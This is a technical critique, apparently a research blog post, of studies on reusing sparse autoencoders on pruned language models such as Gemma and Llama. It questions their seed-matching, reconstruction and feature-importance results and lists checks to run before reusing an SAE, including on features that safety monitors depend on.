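Paulo and Belrose's own experiments also make the rare-feature result look doubtful. They trained nine SAEs on one layer of a small language model, changing only the seed. The rarest features tended to have no counterpart in any other SAE, while the most frequently active ones had a counterpart in all of them, though many unmatched features were also fairly active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that features which fail to reappear with a new seed are mostly rare ones that respond to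 superficial patterns in text. For the rare-feature result to hold, rare features would have to be among the hardest to reproduce on the same model and yet the easiest to reproduce after pruning. That is possible, but shared starting weights seem a more likely explanation for the result.

The match rates of 1.1% to 3.9% are also unusually low. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched between two SAEs for their small model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, even though their test was stricter and required features to match in both the encoder and the decoder. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, but that score is an average correlation between matched features and isn't directly comparable with a match rate.

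Short training may be part of the reason. Borobia and colleagues trained on activations from 1.5 million tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds. An SAE trained on too little data will also have more features near their starting points, which would strengthen the effect of a shared seed.

If this objection is correct, Wanda's higher survival rates could still mean that it changes activations less than magnitude pruning does, because SAEs trained from the same seed develop more similarly when their training data is more similar. But the rates would no longer measure how many of the model's features survived. Borobia and colleagues advise developers to check how often safety-relevant features are active, because rare ones are much more likely to survive. Relying on that advice would be risky until someone repeats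 the comparison with different seeds.

### A good reconstruction of a broken model

Borobia and colleagues also tested the official Gemma Scope SAEs without retraining them, and concluded that the SAEs "remain viable" on models pruned with Wanda at up to 50% sparsity. The table shows the fraction of variance each SAE left unexplained.

| Model and pruning | Variance unexplained | Features active per token | Perplexity |
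|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, unpruned | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3, magnitude 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2, unpruned | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

When half of Gemma 3's weights were removed, the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in the model's activations, but perplexity was 530 times its original value. Calling the SAE viable here makes little sense, because hardly anyone would use this model. The SAE explained over 92% of the variance even in the model with a perplexity above a million. Borobia and colleagues report both variance explained and perplexity but don't discuss the conflict between them.

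Reconstruction scores can stay high even when the pruned model's activations are wrong, because they compare the SAE's output with those same activations. Scores can also be high because a few directions account for most of the variance. If one direction carried 97% of it, an SAE could reconstruct only that direction and leave just 3% unexplained. Something like this may have happened in Gemma 3, since the official SAE explained almost 99% of the variance in the unpruned model with just 11 active features. Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs, which first rescaled every dimension to the same variance, left 37% unexplained.

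Those SAEs even reconstructed the activations of badly damaged models better than those of the original model. For Gemma 3, the share of variance left unexplained fell from 0.367 to 0.241 at 60% Wanda sparsity, where perplexity was 110,751. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning made the activations simpler. This is reasonable, but simpler activations can be a sign that the model has lost information.

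The results for Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity give stronger support for reusing an SAE, because unexplained variance and perplexity both rose only modestly. But the model's perplexity before pruning was suspiciously high, at 410. Borobia and colleagues think this may be partly because they used short stretches of text, and they treat only the relative changes as informative.

### Does survival predict importance?

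The third claim is that surviving features are no more important to the model than lost ones. Borobia and colleagues compared the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models with the 100 that matched worst. For each feature, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without that feature. They measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if the two are identical.

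| Model | Best-matched features | Worst-matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, unpruned | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2, unpruned | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2, unpruned | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The two groups look almost equally important, but the measurement may hide a real difference between them. If the original predictions came from the model without an SAE, as the description implies, the divergence includes all the error from imperfect reconstruction. That error is the same whichever feature is removed, and these SAEs failed to explain 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. For example, if reconstruction alone caused a divergence of 0.690, and removing a feature added 0.005 in one group and 0.010 in the other, the totals would be 0.695 and 0.700. They would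 differ by less than 1%, even though removing a feature from the second group had twice the effect. Borobia and colleagues don't mention this possibility.

The size of the divergence supports the view that it mostly measures the SAE's reconstruction error. With 64 of 9,216 features active at a time, the average feature in Gemma 3 is active on only 0.7% of tokens, and removing an inactive feature should change nothing. An average divergence of about 0.7 is therefore far too large to come from single features. When each of the three models was pruned, the divergence also rose or fell with the SAE's unexplained variance, as this view predicts. Three models are too few for this to be strong evidence by itself.

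A better experiment would compare the full reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus one feature, or subtract only that feature's contribution from the real activations, which would keep reconstruction error out of the model. Either version should compare features that are active equally often, because the best-matched features in this study were mostly rare. Until then, the null result leaves the question open. Gerasimov and colleagues did find a difference for another kind of stability. Features that reappeared with new seeds carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the others had little effect.

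### Checks before reusing an SAE

Before testing the SAE, a researcher should confirm that the compressed model still performs its tasks. The reconstruction score may be good even if the model no longer works, as happened with Gemma 3.

The reconstruction check should run the same SAE on the same text in both models, then measure explained variance and how much predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Rescaling each dimension before computing explained variance would make a few large directions less likely to mask errors in the rest.

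A researcher can check that features fire correctly by comparing each feature's activity in the original and compressed models, token by token, to find where it has stopped or started firing. Gupte and colleagues test firing with a measure called feature absorption, which uses features for the first letter of a word. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short" and a more specific feature fires instead, the more specific one has absorbed that case. Absorption doesn't count cases where a feature stops firing and nothing replaces it. Averaged over all layers of Gemma-2-2B, partial absorption improved slightly after magnitude pruning, from 0.084 to 0.080, while the intervention scores fell sharply. Direct comparison of activity can also find damage that doesn't show up in perplexity, as Duan showed with quantized models.

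A feature that fires correctly in the compressed model may still have lost its effect on the output. To check, the researcher should switch off or strengthen the feature in both the original and compressed models and compare how the intended behaviour changes. Unrelated behaviour should change no more in the compressed model than in the original. Repeating the intervention with random features that are active about as often would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature.

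An SAE can keep its scores on all of Gupte and colleagues' tests and still have features that behave incorrectly on the compressed model, because the tests cover a limited set of concepts and average over many features. Their argument that every standard analysis based on such an SAE will carry over is therefore too optimistic. They point out that a reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of features behaving incorrectly. A safety monitor may depend on a single feature, so its developers need to test that feature on examples of the behaviour it is supposed to detect. If the feature fails, they can train a new SAE on the compressed model or use a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models. A crosscoder makes it easier to see what changed, but it has to be trained again for every new pair of models.
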